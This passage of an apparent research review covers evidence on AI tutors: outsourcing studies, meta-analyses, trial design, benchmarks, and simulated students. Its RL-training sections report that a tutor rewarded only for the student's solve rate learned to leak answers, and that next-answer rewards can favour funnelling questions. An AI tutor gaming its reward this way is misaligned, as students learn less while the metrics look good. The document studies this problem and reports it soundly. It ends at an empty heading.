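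Comparing the groups isn't a fair test of that idea, because the researchers sorted pupils by what they did after adopting AI. Pupils who kept spending an hour on each assignment may have had parents checking on them. A pupil losing interest in school would probably do badly in exams even if AI had done her no harm, and she would probably also rush her homework, which would put her in the outsourcing group. Strömberg and colleagues also warn against treating the link between homework time and exam scores as causal, and add that making pupils spend longer on homework may not help if they don't know how to learn with AI.

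The time that pupils saved also seems too small to explain the 20% fall in their exam scores. It came to 2.2 to 2.8 hours a week, or about 5–6% of their total study time. The researchers offer several other explanations, which are plausible but which the study didn't test. Pupils who skip homework lose retrieval practice, and may then follow less of the next lesson. Those who outsourced their weekend homework, the only kind the researchers timed, probably also outsourced smaller assignments during the week.

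### Word problems and graphs on an American platform

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, used data from ALEKS, a mathematics platform with more than four million students a year. They compared two kinds of problem, so they didn't need to know who used AI or when anyone started. A student can copy a word problem into a chatbot and paste the answer back within seconds. A graph problem takes more work, because the student has to read a plot on the screen and then draw or move something on it.

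If students were using chatbots, the time they spent on word problems should have fallen after ChatGPT appeared, while the time they spent on graph problems should have changed much less. Changes that affected both equally, such as a weaker cohort or a platform update, would not alter the difference between them.

The researchers had 3.2 million records of students working on problems between 2015 and 2025. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, study time on word problems fell relative to graph problems by these amounts:

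| | Fall in study time | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| College | 26.9% | 19.0% to 34.2% |
| High school | 31.3% | 25.4% to 37.3% |
| Middle school | 9.0% | 2.9% to 14.9% |
| Grade 5 | 1.3% | −6.7% to 8.8% |

A 27% fall would cut the time spent on a four-minute problem to just under three minutes. Time on graph problems stayed about the same. The youngest children, who probably had the least freedom to use a chatbot, showed no clear change.

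Before ChatGPT, college and high school students had been getting slightly slower at word problems relative to graph problems. If that trend would have continued without ChatGPT, the true fall is around 36% or 37%, which is larger than the fall shown in the table.

Students might also have become faster because they had got better at word problems, perhaps by learning from chatbots. If so, they should have become faster in supervised tests too. Rismanchian and colleagues checked this with a placement test on the same platform. More than 400 American colleges use the test to decide which mathematics course new students can take, and students sit it either under supervision at a test centre or at home. After ChatGPT's release, response times on word problems fell by 11.6% relative to graph problems in the unsupervised tests, but didn't fall in the supervised ones (interval −3% to +3%).

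### From faster work to worse answers

Students usually first take the placement test at home, practise on the platform, and then take the test again. Rismanchian and colleagues used the second attempt to see whether students had learned less from their practice. The platform normally chooses questions based on a student's earlier answers, which would distort the comparison, so they used only the one extra question in each 30-question test that was chosen at random. That left 6,698 supervised answers to 66 questions, far fewer than the millions of records behind the study times.

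Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem in a supervised test fell by 25% relative to graph problems, with an interval from 2% to 44%. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If students used to get 60% of the questions right, their odds were 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5. A 25% fall would reduce those odds to 1.125, which means about 53% right. The ends of the interval would give scores of 46% and just under 60%.

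FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* reports a much bigger drop, from about 80% correct to about 60%, and describes it as a reduction of roughly 25% in the odds. But that drop would reduce the odds by more than 60%, from 4 to 1.5. A 25% reduction in the odds would lower the share correct from 80% to only 75%.

The result is close to what chance could produce. To test this, the researchers randomly reshuffled the labels marking questions as word problems or graph problems and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. An effect at least as large appeared in 5.6% of the shuffles, or 2.7% when they swapped labels only between questions of similar difficulty.

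In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem rose by 85%. Students who started at 60% correct would now get about 74%. Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use can explain why scores rose at home and fell under supervision. The rise at home is good evidence that students used chatbots during the test, but the fall under supervision could have a different cause. For example, if students had become weaker readers since the pandemic, they would have struggled more with word problems than with graphs, and a chatbot would have hidden this at home.

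A student might also do worse on the second test because she used a chatbot on the first. If the chatbot answered her word problems, the platform would rate her as already able to do them and might set her other exercises instead. Her AI use would then have lowered her score by changing what she practised, not by doing her practice for her.

The study times come from people taking courses on ALEKS and the test scores from people taking the placement test, so the data can't link a student's practice to that student's test score. Rismanchian and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed AI use directly and can't show that the students who rushed their practice were the ones who later failed.

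McGraw Hill, the company that owns ALEKS, employs four of the paper's five authors, and the fifth has interned there. The finding that students can get past ALEKS exercises with a chatbot reflects poorly on the platform. Still, people with a stake in the product chose how to analyse the data, so it would help if outside researchers repeated the analysis. The authors offer anonymised data on request.

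### How the chatbots behaved

Together, the studies make it very likely that many students use chatbots to get through homework with less effort. Their methods have different weaknesses. Misremembered adoption dates can't affect the ALEKS results, and weaker reading skills can't explain why Chinese pupils' marks fell after they started using AI. Both studies also found losses on supervised tests, although the ALEKS estimate is uncertain and the Chinese one may be too large.

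Neither study includes any conversations with a chatbot. A Chinese pupil who finished an assignment in 30 minutes might have typed "just give me the answers", or she might have asked how to start and received a full solution she didn't want. Only the second would be a clear case of an assistant helping more than it was asked to. The Chinese pupils also used several assistants, and the researchers didn't compare results between them, so that study can't show whether some did more harm than others. ALEKS doesn't record whether a student used a chatbot, or which one.

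The studies measure the combined effect of what students asked for, what the assistants gave them, and homework that students could complete by copying. They can't show what would happen if assistants gave hints by default. Strömberg and colleagues point out that tutoring tools already exist in China, often free or cheap, and that most pupils didn't choose them.

To isolate the effect of its chatbot's behaviour, a company could give hints by default to a random half of the students who use it, then compare the two groups' exam results. Researchers would also need to know whether the students given hints had switched to another chatbot.

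### Homework scores as a failing signal of learning

Teachers and parents have long used homework marks to judge how a child is doing. The marks were a useful guide for the Chinese pupils who weren't using AI, since those with better homework scores also did better in exams. But among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with higher homework scores did worse in exams. Pupils with average homework scores took about 62 minutes per assignment, while those who scored 20% above average took about 43.

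A teacher who looks at this homework will see improvement. She may still not notice anything unusual when the exam results arrive, because she usually sees only one subject. Among pupils not using AI, a 20% fall in the average across all subjects is extremely rare, but Strömberg and colleagues found a fall of that size in a single subject in about 4% of their monthly records for these pupils.

ALEKS, a program that adapts to each student, estimates what a student knows from her answers. If a chatbot supplied them, the program may overestimate her skills and move her on to harder material before she is ready. Any AI tutor that adjusts its help to a student's homework results could have the same problem.

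Schools could give less weight to homework marks, but students would then have less reason to do the practice. In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) tried a different solution in a ten-week probability course at Stanford University. They randomly assigned students either to hand in homework for a grade as usual or to attend a weekly tutorial in groups of four. The tutorial students still had to submit their homework, but it didn't count towards their grade. Instead, each had to solve a new version of one of the problems on a board, without notes.

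One homework problem was to find the chance of getting a flush (five cards of the same suit) in a form of poker. In the tutorial, a student had to find the chance that two partners at bridge hold at least ten cards of one suit between them. The method is the same, but a memorised solution to the homework problem wouldn't solve the tutorial one. Tutors graded effort and engagement rather than correct answers, so a student who had prepared and got stuck could still get full marks.

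The tutorial students scored about 15 percentage points higher on the midterm and 11 points higher on the final. These are large gains, although the analysis covers only 66 of the 80 students who enrolled. The experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit came from making it pointless to copy from a chatbot. Tutorial students also had to explain their reasoning aloud and got regular attention from a tutor, while the other group's weekly sessions were optional in practice, so tutorials like these might have raised scores just as much before chatbots existed.

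## How the choice of test changes the verdict

Some researchers score work that students did with an AI tutor and call the result learning. These scores are a poor guide to learning for a similar reason that homework marks became one once pupils could have AI do the homework. Other researchers score only the tutor's replies and never test a student.

### What 88 studies measured

In October 2026, Adak and colleagues placed 88 studies of AI tutors on their five-rung ladder, each at the highest rung its evidence reached:

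| Strongest evidence | Studies |
|---|---|
| Checks on single replies or parts of a system | 12 |
| Judgements of teaching quality | 49 |
| Results within the task or conversation | 17 |
| Learning gains in real students | 9 |
| Transfer or delayed retention | 1 |

The one study on the top rung is the NUMI trial in Tennessee.

Adak and colleagues caution that these shares aren't failure rates. Many of the papers are about one part of a tutor, such as a program that estimates what a student knows, and their authors never claimed that anyone had learned from it. A fairer comparison uses the 34 studies that reported some result for the student or the task, ten of which measured learning.

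The number of studies on the top rung also depends on which studies the researchers included and how they defined delay. The 88 studies don't include the Turkish experiment or the one at Middlebury, where students took another test a week later. The Taipei trial is one rung down, although much of its final exam covered material from weeks or months before. Looser rules might have put three studies on the top rung instead of one, which would still be very few.

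### Why pooled results disagree

Several meta-analyses, which pool many studies into one average effect, have reported large gains from ChatGPT. Liu, Zuo and Lu (2025), in *The Impact of ChatGPT on Students' Academic Achievement*, put the average at 0.58 standard deviations (SD). Deng and colleagues put it at 0.70 SD across 62 studies, and Jin Wang and Wenxiang Fan put it at 0.87 SD across 51. For comparison, the median gain from earlier computer tutors, which experts built for teaching, was 0.66 SD. Contractor and Reyes cite a median of 0.10 SD across 747 randomised trials in education.

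The journal retracted Wang and Fan's paper in April 2026. According to Government Technology, an American news magazine, the publisher said that discrepancies had undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and conclusions. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT* reports numerous errors in the data Wang and Fan took from the studies. *Adjusting for Publication Bias Reveals No Evidence for the Effect of ChatGPT* corrected for the tendency of studies with striking results to get published more often, and found no evidence of a benefit.

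Critics also say that these averages mix work done with AI and learning measured without it. In *Color Me Confounded*, Lawson, Martella and colleagues (2026) checked this by going back to the studies that Deng's team and Wang and Fan had pooled. Among comparisons that tested students directly instead of asking them how much they had learned, the ChatGPT group could still use ChatGPT during the final test in 7 of 48 from Deng's set and 8 of 36 from Wang and Fan's. In one study, students translated a text with ChatGPT while the control group translated it by hand.

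The criticism is correct, but it probably explains only part of the large averages. Suppose the 48 comparisons in Deng's set had a simple average of 0.70 SD. For the 41 without ChatGPT in the test to average 0.18 SD, the other seven would have to average about 3.7 SD, which isn't plausible.

Unequal teaching is a more common problem. Lawson and colleagues could confirm that both groups got the same kinds of teaching in only 11 of 63 comparisons from Deng's set and 4 of 46 from Wang and Fan's. In about half the comparisons, the papers gave too little information to tell. Where the teaching clearly differed, it nearly always favoured the ChatGPT group, for example by giving only that group feedback. Any gain might then come from getting feedback at all, whatever its source.

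The gains may still be real despite these flaws. The studies that found no difference between groups weren't clearly better controlled than those that found a benefit. Weidlich, Gašević and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in education*, argue that the pooled effects could be too high or too low. The two large averages also aren't independent confirmation of each other, because Deng's review included 31 of the 51 papers Wang and Fan used.

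Contractor and Reyes set much stricter rules for their meta-analysis. They accepted only randomised experiments with at least 50 students, an unaided test and a control group without AI. They found 13 such experiments besides their own, and the average effect was 0.18 SD.

This is the best of the pooled estimates, but it isn't a good forecast for any particular tool. It combines ordinary chatbots with tutors that withhold answers, and the individual results run from −0.19 SD for GPT Base to 0.86 SD for engineering students who got guidance on prompting the AI. Because participants had to be students, it also excludes Shen and Tamkin's engineers and the adults who practised fractions online, who did worse after using AI. Only one of the 13 experiments included a retention test. In it, Kazemitabaar and colleagues taught Python to 69 beginners aged 10 to 17, some of whom could use an AI code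 generator.

### What the broader reviews conclude

Other reviews describe the evidence without averaging it. For *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues searched a Stanford University collection of 818 papers relevant to schools. They found 20 with strong evidence of cause and effect, 14 of them about students' use of AI. None of those 14 studies took place in an American school. Students generally did better while they had AI, but results were mixed once they had to work alone. Fesler and colleagues also concluded that tools designed for teaching, such as chatbots that guide students' reasoning instead of giving answers, showed more promise than general-purpose tools.

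The evidence for that last conclusion looked weaker by November 2026, when Walker, Fesler and colleagues updated the review. The number of strong papers had risen to 52. They report that tools built for education don't always beat general-purpose chatbots, and that it is still unclear which features matter most. Students seem to learn more when they use AI to understand material than when they use it to produce work, but neither use helps consistently. A few studies found gains that lasted between three days and a week, but Walker and colleagues say the evidence still doesn't show whether AI tools can produce long-term gains.

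Most of the papers in the update are preprints, which other researchers haven't yet formally reviewed. A language model did the first round of screening and may have rejected good studies before a person saw them.

The OECD (2026) takes a firmer position in its *Digital Education Outlook*. It says that generative AI can support learning when clear teaching principles guide its use, but that without them, handing tasks to AI improves performance "with no real learning gains". The Turkish results support this, but at Middlebury even the students who had an ordinary chatbot write for them scored no worse on the tests than the control group.

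### Five choices that can change a result

Some of this disagreement comes from how researchers design and report their trials. Each row of this table shows two results from the same study:

| Choice | Study | One result | Another result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI available in the test? | Turkish pupils with GPT Base | 48% higher with it | 17% lower without it |
| When is the test? | Kazemitabaar's beginners | −0.05 SD straight away | +0.41 SD a week later |
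| Are the problems familiar? | Fence tutor | +0.24 SD on harder versions of practised problems | No clear difference on other problems |
| What did the control group get? | LearnLM | 10 points ahead of pre-written hints | 5.5 points ahead of human tutors |
| Whose results count? | Middlebury students | +0.27 SD for everyone offered AI | +0.40 SD for those who used it because of the offer |

**AI present or absent.** A test taken with AI measures only performance, which may be all an employer needs to know. In *The Dissociation of Performance and Learning in AI-Supported Programming Education*, a Technical University of Munich study, 275 students did a programming exercise with a tutor that gave hints, with ChatGPT, or without AI. Both AI groups scored higher on the exercise than the group without AI, but neither understood the concepts significantly better. Researchers also have to make sure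 that students don't use AI on a test meant to be taken without it, since some Middlebury students cheated even with supervisors in the room.

**Immediate or delayed.** In Kazemitabaar's study, beginners with AI did 1.67 SD better during training but no better on a test straight afterwards. A week later they may have done better at modifying code, though with so few students the difference could be due to chance. If the gain was real, an immediate test alone would have missed it. In Roediger and Karpicke's experiments, an immediate test was misleading in the opposite direction, because it favoured the students who forgot more. Researchers therefore need both tests to see how much students learned and how much of it lasted. However, some students will miss the delayed test, and if more of them come from one group, the comparison is no longer fair.

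**Practised or new material.** A gain on problems like the ones students practised isn't evidence of transfer. Sometimes a test covers material that only one group was taught. In a Nigerian trial by De Simone and colleagues, pupils practised English with a chatbot and also learned about AI and digital skills. The researchers reported one result that combined all three subjects. Contractor and Reyes left it out and used the English results, which were 0.24 SD on the researchers' own test and 0.21 SD on the school's regular exam.

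In the engineering study with the 0.86 SD gain, the control group had only lecture slides. Students who used AI without guidance did just 0.09 SD better than that group, which suggests that most of the gain came from the guidance. A trial with only the guided group and the control group could not have shown this.

The best control group depends on the decision someone has to make. A school thinking of buying a tutor should compare it with what pupils use now. A developer deciding whether an assistant should give hints or answers needs to compare two versions of the same assistant. In almost a third of the comparisons Lawson and colleagues checked, the paper gave little more than a label for the control group, such as "lecture method", so readers can't tell which decision the result could inform.

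**Everyone offered AI or only users.** At Middlebury, offering students AI raised the share who used it by about 67 percentage points. The average gain across everyone offered AI was 0.27 SD. Contractor and Reyes estimated the effect on students who used AI because of the offer by, in essence, dividing that gain by the increase in use (0.27 ÷ 0.67 = 0.40 SD). This assumes that the offer had no effect on students whose AI use it didn't change.

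Both figures are legitimate. A school can offer a tutor but can't make pupils use it properly, so it should look at the result for everyone offered it. A student who intends to use the tutor may care more about the result for users. Neither figure comes from comparing users with non-users, which would be biased because keener students are more likely to use the tutor.

### How many students a trial needs

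Most trials of AI tutors are too small to detect realistic effects. If there are n students in each of two groups, chance makes the difference between their averages vary with a standard error of √(2/n), measured in SD. By the usual convention, a difference is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a trial to have an 80% chance of passing that threshold, the true effect, d, has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

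d = 2.8 × √(2/n), so n ≈ 16/d²

Halving the effect therefore quadruples the number of students needed:

| True effect | Students needed per group |
|---|---|
| 0.87 SD | 21 |
| 0.30 SD | 180 |
| 0.18 SD | 490 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,600 |
| 0.07 SD | 3,300 |

Seven of the 13 experiments that Contractor and Reyes found had 187 students or fewer in total. Even if 187 students are split equally between two groups, a trial can reliably detect only effects of about 0.41 SD or more. The NUMI trial was far larger and found a gain of 0.07 SD between two groups of roughly 1,600 tested pupils each. But if that was the true effect, a trial of this size had only about a 50% chance of detecting it.

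Small studies can also make an effect look much larger than it is. With 20 students per group, a difference has to be at least 0.62 SD to be significant. If the true effect is 0.18 SD, about nine in ten such studies will find nothing significant, and any significant gain will be more than three times the true effect. If journals mostly publish significant results, a meta-analysis will average mostly exaggerated effects. This may be why Liu, Zuo and Lu found larger effects in studies with 21 to 40 participants than in studies of other sizes, although researchers may also supervise students more closely in small studies.

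Researchers need even more students if they randomise whole classes, because classmates tend to have similar scores. The number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the class size and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes. With 25 students per class and an invented but reasonable ρ of 0.15, the factor is 4.6. To detect 0.3 SD, a trial would need about 820 students (33 classes) per group instead of 180. To detect 0.07 SD, it would need about 600 classes per group.

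Low use also increases the number of pupils a trial needs. If a tutor raises users' scores by 0.3 SD but only half of the pupils use it, the average gain is 0.15 SD, and the trial needs four times as many pupils to detect it. A test before the trial reduces the number needed. If its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the final ones, researchers can adjust for them and need only about half as many pupils.

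### A design for a sound evaluation

A sound trial could test whether it is better for an assistant to give hints or full answers to 13-year-olds who are learning to solve equations. Researchers would randomly assign pupils within each class to one of three groups, all of which would work on the same problems in twelve supervised 40-minute lessons over six weeks:

- The first group would have no AI, but would see a worked solution after each attempt.
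- The second would have a chatbot that gives the full solution whenever a pupil asks.
- The third would have a tutor that asks for an attempt, then gives a hint, and shows a worked example only after a genuine try.

Both chatbots would use the same language model and, unlike the two programs in the Turkish experiment, would have the same solutions and teachers' notes. The researchers would publish both prompts and a full description of what the group without AI received.

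All pupils would take a test before the first lesson, another at the end of the last one, and a third six weeks later. The tests would be on paper and supervised, and the markers wouldn't know which group a pupil was in. Some questions would resemble the practice problems. Others would require pupils to set up an equation themselves, as in the problem about ticket prices. As in the NUMI trial, a few would cover a topic nobody had practised, such as angles, to show whether any gain was specific to the practised topic.

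The researchers would publish their analysis plan before the trial. The main result would be the difference between the hint group and the full-answer group on the equation questions six weeks later. This comparison would include everyone assigned to those groups, however little they used the AI. Scores during practice, time spent and the effect on regular users would be secondary results.

The trial would need about 710 pupils per group to detect a difference of 0.15 SD. Adjusting for the first test would reduce this to about 360, and allowing for one pupil in ten to miss the last test would raise it to 400. With three groups, that makes 1,200 pupils, or 48 classes of 25. Pupils in different groups might share answers, so teachers would have to keep them working separately. Randomising whole classes would prevent most of this sharing but would require several times as many pupils.

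If the full-answer group did best in practice but fell behind the hint group six weeks later, that would be good evidence that full answers gave too much help. But if the hint group did no better than the group without AI, withholding answers would have avoided the harm of an ordinary chatbot, yet the school could have got the same result with worked solutions on paper.

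## Scoring and training tutors without real students

A trial like the one just described takes about three months and 1,200 pupils. A developer who wants to compare twenty versions of a tutor, or adjust one thousands of times in training, can't wait that long. Developers instead use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic scoring, and simulated students, which are language models that play the learner. Neither can show that a person learned anything, which is why most of the 88 studies in Adak and colleagues' survey are on the lower rungs of the ladder. But both show how tutors behave, including how readily they over-help.

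### What benchmarks score

*MathTutorBench* (Macina, Daheim and colleagues, 2025) tests three kinds of skill. For mathematics, a model solves word problems and breaks solutions into guiding questions. For understanding students, it checks whether a student's working is right, finds the first wrong step, and works out the correct answer in a conversation where the student has proposed a wrong one. For teaching, it writes the tutor's next reply in an unfinished conversation.

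A computer can easily mark most of these tasks. If the algebra student's working begins with 3x − 4 = 2x + 5, that line is the first wrong step. But there are many good replies to her, so Macina and colleagues trained a small language model to score them. They used pairs of replies to the same student, in which one reply had more of the features they wanted, such as a guiding question, or gave away less of the solution. In its simplest form, the training minimises −log σ(b − w), where b and w are the scores of the better and worse replies and σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The whole expression shrinks as b rises above w. A tutor's "win rate" is how often its reply scores higher than the one a human teacher wrote at the same point.

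*SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) scores tutors on harm. Suppose a student working on 3x + 5 = 20 asks whether x = 2. Replying "No, x = 5" with full working counts as harmful, although it is correct and clear. A safe tutor would have her put 2 into the equation and see what happens. The paper tests ten open-weight models and GPT-5-mini on 11 categories of harm in mathematics, physics and chemistry.

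According to the paper's results, GPT-5-mini, the newest model tested, behaved harmfully more than 60% of the time in only one to three categories when answering a single question, depending on the subject. In longer conversations, it did so in nine or ten. The single-question results contradict the paper's claim that every model exceeded 60% in at least five categories even when answering a single question.

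In the paper, the rate of "pedagogical" harm rose from 17.7% for single questions to 77.8% in conversations. This category includes trusting the AI too much and becoming dependent on it. Across all categories, the average rise was 6 to 11 percentage points. The researchers wrote the conversations so that the student pushed harder and harder towards a particular failure, and kept only the conversations that another model judged unsafe. The rates therefore describe tutors under pressure rather than in ordinary use.

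The newest scores come from Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*. They used TutorMoments, a benchmark that starts from moments in real tutoring transcripts and continues the conversation with a simulated student. A language model then scores the tutor from 0 to 1. They ran each tutor twice, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that stated the scoring criteria:

| | Avoids over-helping, plain prompt | Avoids over-helping, criteria given | Pushes for rigour, plain prompt | Pushes for rigour, criteria given |
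|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.52 | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| EDUARDO-27B | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

EDUARDO-27B is a version of Qwen3.8-27B that the researchers trained to tutor. With the plain prompt, it was the best at avoiding over-helping, but the two commercial models overtook it once they were given the criteria. So the commercial models over-help more by default than from a lack of ability, though some of their improvement may just come from writing replies that fit the scoring model's criteria.

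The human tutors in the transcripts didn't set a very high standard either. In about 29% of their moves, they told students answers or solved the problem with them.

### Good solvers are not always good tutors

In the original MathTutorBench results, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, solved 88% of the word problems, but its replies beat the human teacher's only 6% of the time. LLaMA3.2-3B, a small general model, solved 60%, and its replies beat the teacher's 64% of the time. Across all eight models, the two scores were almost uncorrelated, with a correlation of about −0.06.

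Macina and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between knowing the subject and teaching it. That seems too strong, because Google's LearnLM-1.5-Pro solved the most problems (94%) and tied for the highest win rate. The models they compared are also old. In the 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro averages 0.80 on the benchmark's student-understanding and teaching tasks and EDUARDO-27B averages 0.79, and EDUARDO-27B's training didn't reduce its ability to solve problems. A model can apparently be good at both, but improving its mathematics won't automatically improve its teaching.

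Newer benchmarks give similar results. In *From Solver to Tutor*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) find that leading models do very well on school mathematics tasks with checkable solutions but have trouble applying teaching principles such as challenging the student.

*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (2026) reports that GPT-4 and GPT-5 were much better at checking a student's steps on problems they could solve themselves, but still did poorly on solutions that contained an error. To find the first wrong line, a model has to follow the student's reasoning, which it doesn't need to do to solve the problem.

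A tutor also has to stand by a correct judgment. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on 200 engineering problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars that hold up bridges and roofs. When a student pushed back, some models almost never rejected the student's correct work, while other models often did, even on problems they had solved themselves. A model's skill at solving the problems only partly predicted how often it made this mistake. The researchers ran each model only once, so small differences between models may not mean much.

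### Do model judges agree with teachers?

Most of these scores come from a model judge, a language model that rates the tutor's replies. Macina and colleagues tested such judges on 482 pairs of replies from real online tutoring. In each pair, a novice tutor had written one reply and an expert teacher had improved it to make the other. The scorer that the researchers trained preferred the expert's version 84% of the time. General models prompted to act as judges did so less than 70% of the time, even with detailed teaching guidelines.

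They also tried the kind of reward models developers use to predict which replies people will like, and these did only slightly better than chance. This fits the argument that training on a short-sighted objective doesn't favour good tutoring, although these models date from 2024 and companies may now use better ones.

A scorer that agrees with experts 84% of the time can still be wrong about whether students learn. Experts tended to replace answers with hints and questions, so the scorer may have learned only to recognise replies in that form. The funnelling tutor that broke up the ticket problem for the student also asked a question at every step, so it might well have scored highly.

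For SafeTutors, three language models voted on each reply. Two doctoral students with teaching experience then labelled a sample of 900 single replies and 300 conversations. Hazra and colleagues report a kappa of 0.76, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, but they don't make clear whether this measures the doctoral students' agreement with the models or with each other. Adak and colleagues cite other research in which model judges matched human labels on some aspects of teaching but not others.

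### What counts as giving the answer away

Answer leakage is the share of conversations in which the tutor gives away the solution. The result depends heavily on what counts as giving it away. *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct leaked the answer in 29% of conversations. A year later, Macina, Kapur and Sachan reported 93% for the same model, with the same simulated student.

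The judge and the prompts had changed, and the later definition of a leak was much stricter. It includes naming the key method before the student has tried anything, or leaving her only arithmetic to do. Hints phrased as questions can also be leaks, so "What do you get when you factor out x?" counts as giving the step away.

The stricter definition is better because it catches funnelling as well as plain answers. But readers can't compare leakage rates across papers that define a leak differently, and a company could report a low rate just by defining a leak narrowly.

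### Simulated students

A simulated student is usually a general language model instructed to play, say, a 13-year-old who struggles with brackets. It can have thousands of conversations overnight, and researchers can return to the same point in a conversation and try a different reply from the tutor.

The model playing this pupil can already expand brackets, so it has to imitate confusion. It may stop doing so at the first hint, which would make a tutor that gives poor hints look effective. The simulated pupil also reads and answers every message, whereas most pupils in the Tennessee trial rarely wrote to Khanmigo.

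Adak and colleagues describe two comparisons that confirm such problems occur. In one, by Martynova and colleagues (2025), teachers tutored simulated students and found the students' attentiveness, language, emotions and consistency unrealistic. In the other, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) compared simulated students with real ones and found differences in what they did in conversation, the errors they made and how they learned.

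For a researcher comparing hints with full answers, the most important thing to simulate accurately is how students respond to help. A simulated student might make realistic mistakes but learn far too easily from a hint, or learn as much from reading an answer as from working it out. Adak and colleagues therefore recommend checking each simulator for its intended use. A simulator that correctly predicts which problems students find hard may be useless for testing a tutor that asks questions.

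One solution is to use a weak model as the student and let it make its own mistakes. Macina, Kapur and Sachan use Llama-3.1-8B, which solves about 28% of their problems without help, and don't tell it to act confused. Its errors are real, but the researchers acknowledge that it lacks emotions, the limits of human working memory, and the misconceptions that children develop as they grow up.

Another approach is to build the simulator from records of real learners, as *StudentSim* (2026) does. Experts judged a tutor trained with this simulator to be more accurate, more personal and better at guiding than one trained with a simulator that relied only on a prompt. This is encouraging, but the experts rated the tutoring and didn't measure what anyone learned from it.

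### Rewarding a solved problem

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as a tutor, with Llama-3.1-8B as the student. Training repeats these steps:

1. The tutor and the student have eight separate conversations about the same mathematics problem.
2. After each one, the student tries the problem several times with the conversation still in view. The share of correct attempts is s.
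3. Model judges check whether the tutor leaked the answer and whether it guided the student well. If every judge accepts the conversation, a = 1, and otherwise a = 0.
4. The conversation earns the reward r = s + (a − 1)λ, so a rejected conversation loses λ.
5. The training software adjusts the tutor to make replies like those in the higher-scoring conversations more likely.

Suppose the student solves the problem 90% of the time after being told the answer and 60% of the time after hints, and the judges reject only the conversation that gives the answer. With λ = 0, telling earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6, so the tutor learns to tell. With λ = 0.5, telling earns 0.4 and hinting still earns 0.6, so the tutor learns to hint. In this example, the tutor switches to hinting once λ exceeds 0.3.

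The real results follow this pattern:

| Tutor | Rise in student's solve rate, percentage points | Conversations with leaked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained with λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| Trained with λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| Trained with λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| Trained with λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

With no penalty (λ = 0), the tutor learned to give away answers without being told to, because that was the easiest way to raise the student's score. Over-helping is thought to arise the same way in ordinary assistants. A moderate penalty prevented most of the leaked answers and kept most of the gain in score.

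But the gain isn't learning, because the simulated student retries the same problem with the tutor's messages in front of it, like the algebra student solving 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 with the hints still on her screen. The reward measures performance on the current task, minus a penalty for the most obvious way of cheating. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say that a real measure of learning would be a delayed test of transfer, and that they haven't tried their tutors with real students.

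### Rewarding the next answer

A developer can reward each of a tutor's replies instead of waiting for the end of the conversation. Scarlatos and colleagues (2025) did this, according to a summary by Adak and colleagues. They used a model to predict the probability that the student's next answer would be correct, and combined this prediction with a score for teaching quality. They then trained the tutor on pairs of possible replies to prefer the one with the better combined score.

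A common form of preference training minimises −log σ(β(A − B)). A is the change since training began in the log probability that the tutor writes the preferred reply, and B is the same change for the other reply. β controls how strongly the training pushes A and B apart.

The difficulty lies in how the preferred reply gets chosen. Suppose the algebra student has just written 3x − 4, and the tutor could reply in either of these ways:

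| Reply | Predicted chance that her next answer is right | Teaching quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 3 times 4?" | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.45 |
| "Which terms does the 3 multiply?" | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.40 |

With these invented numbers, the narrower question gets the higher reward, although it leaves the student less to work out herself. A tutor can most easily get a correct next answer by asking an easier question, so this reward can encourage funnelling unless the quality score carries enough weight. The reward measures task success one message later, and a right answer to "What is 3 times 4?" doesn't show that the student can expand a bracket.

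### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

Xin Shi and colleagues (2026) judge a reply partly by what happens later in the conversation. The general idea is to pause at one point, try each possible reply, and have the tutor and a simulated student continue several times from each one. If a reply's N continuations end with results R₁ to R_N, its value is the average, (R₁ + … + R_N)/N. Replies with higher values then become the preferred ones in training.

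This can credit a question that slows the student down at first but helps her five messages later. It can also expose a series of pleasant, well-worded replies that make no progress. Adak and colleagues cite the work as evidence that good scores for single replies don't guarantee an effective conversation.

Whether it rewards learning depends on what R measures. Suppose "What is 3 times 4?" leads the simulated student to finish the current problem in 9 of 10 continuations, and "Which terms does the 3 multiply?" does so in 7. The first, narrower question scores higher. If R instead measured whether the student solves a new equation without the tutor, the results might be 4 and 6, and the second question would score higher. Looking further ahead doesn't help much if R still measures only whether the student finishes the same problem.

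Later results are also noisier. With only ten continuations for each reply, chance could easily produce a gap between 9 and 7. The developer can run more continuations, but they all depend on the simulated student reacting as a real one would.

Rewards that cover the whole conversation also create new incentives. *PEARL* (2026) combines scores for several aspects of questioning and subtracts points for long conversations. The penalty may keep a tutor from asking endless questions, which teachers supervising LearnLM often had to stop, but it could also discourage the tutor from giving a student time to work something out.

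### Testing the simulated student on a new problem

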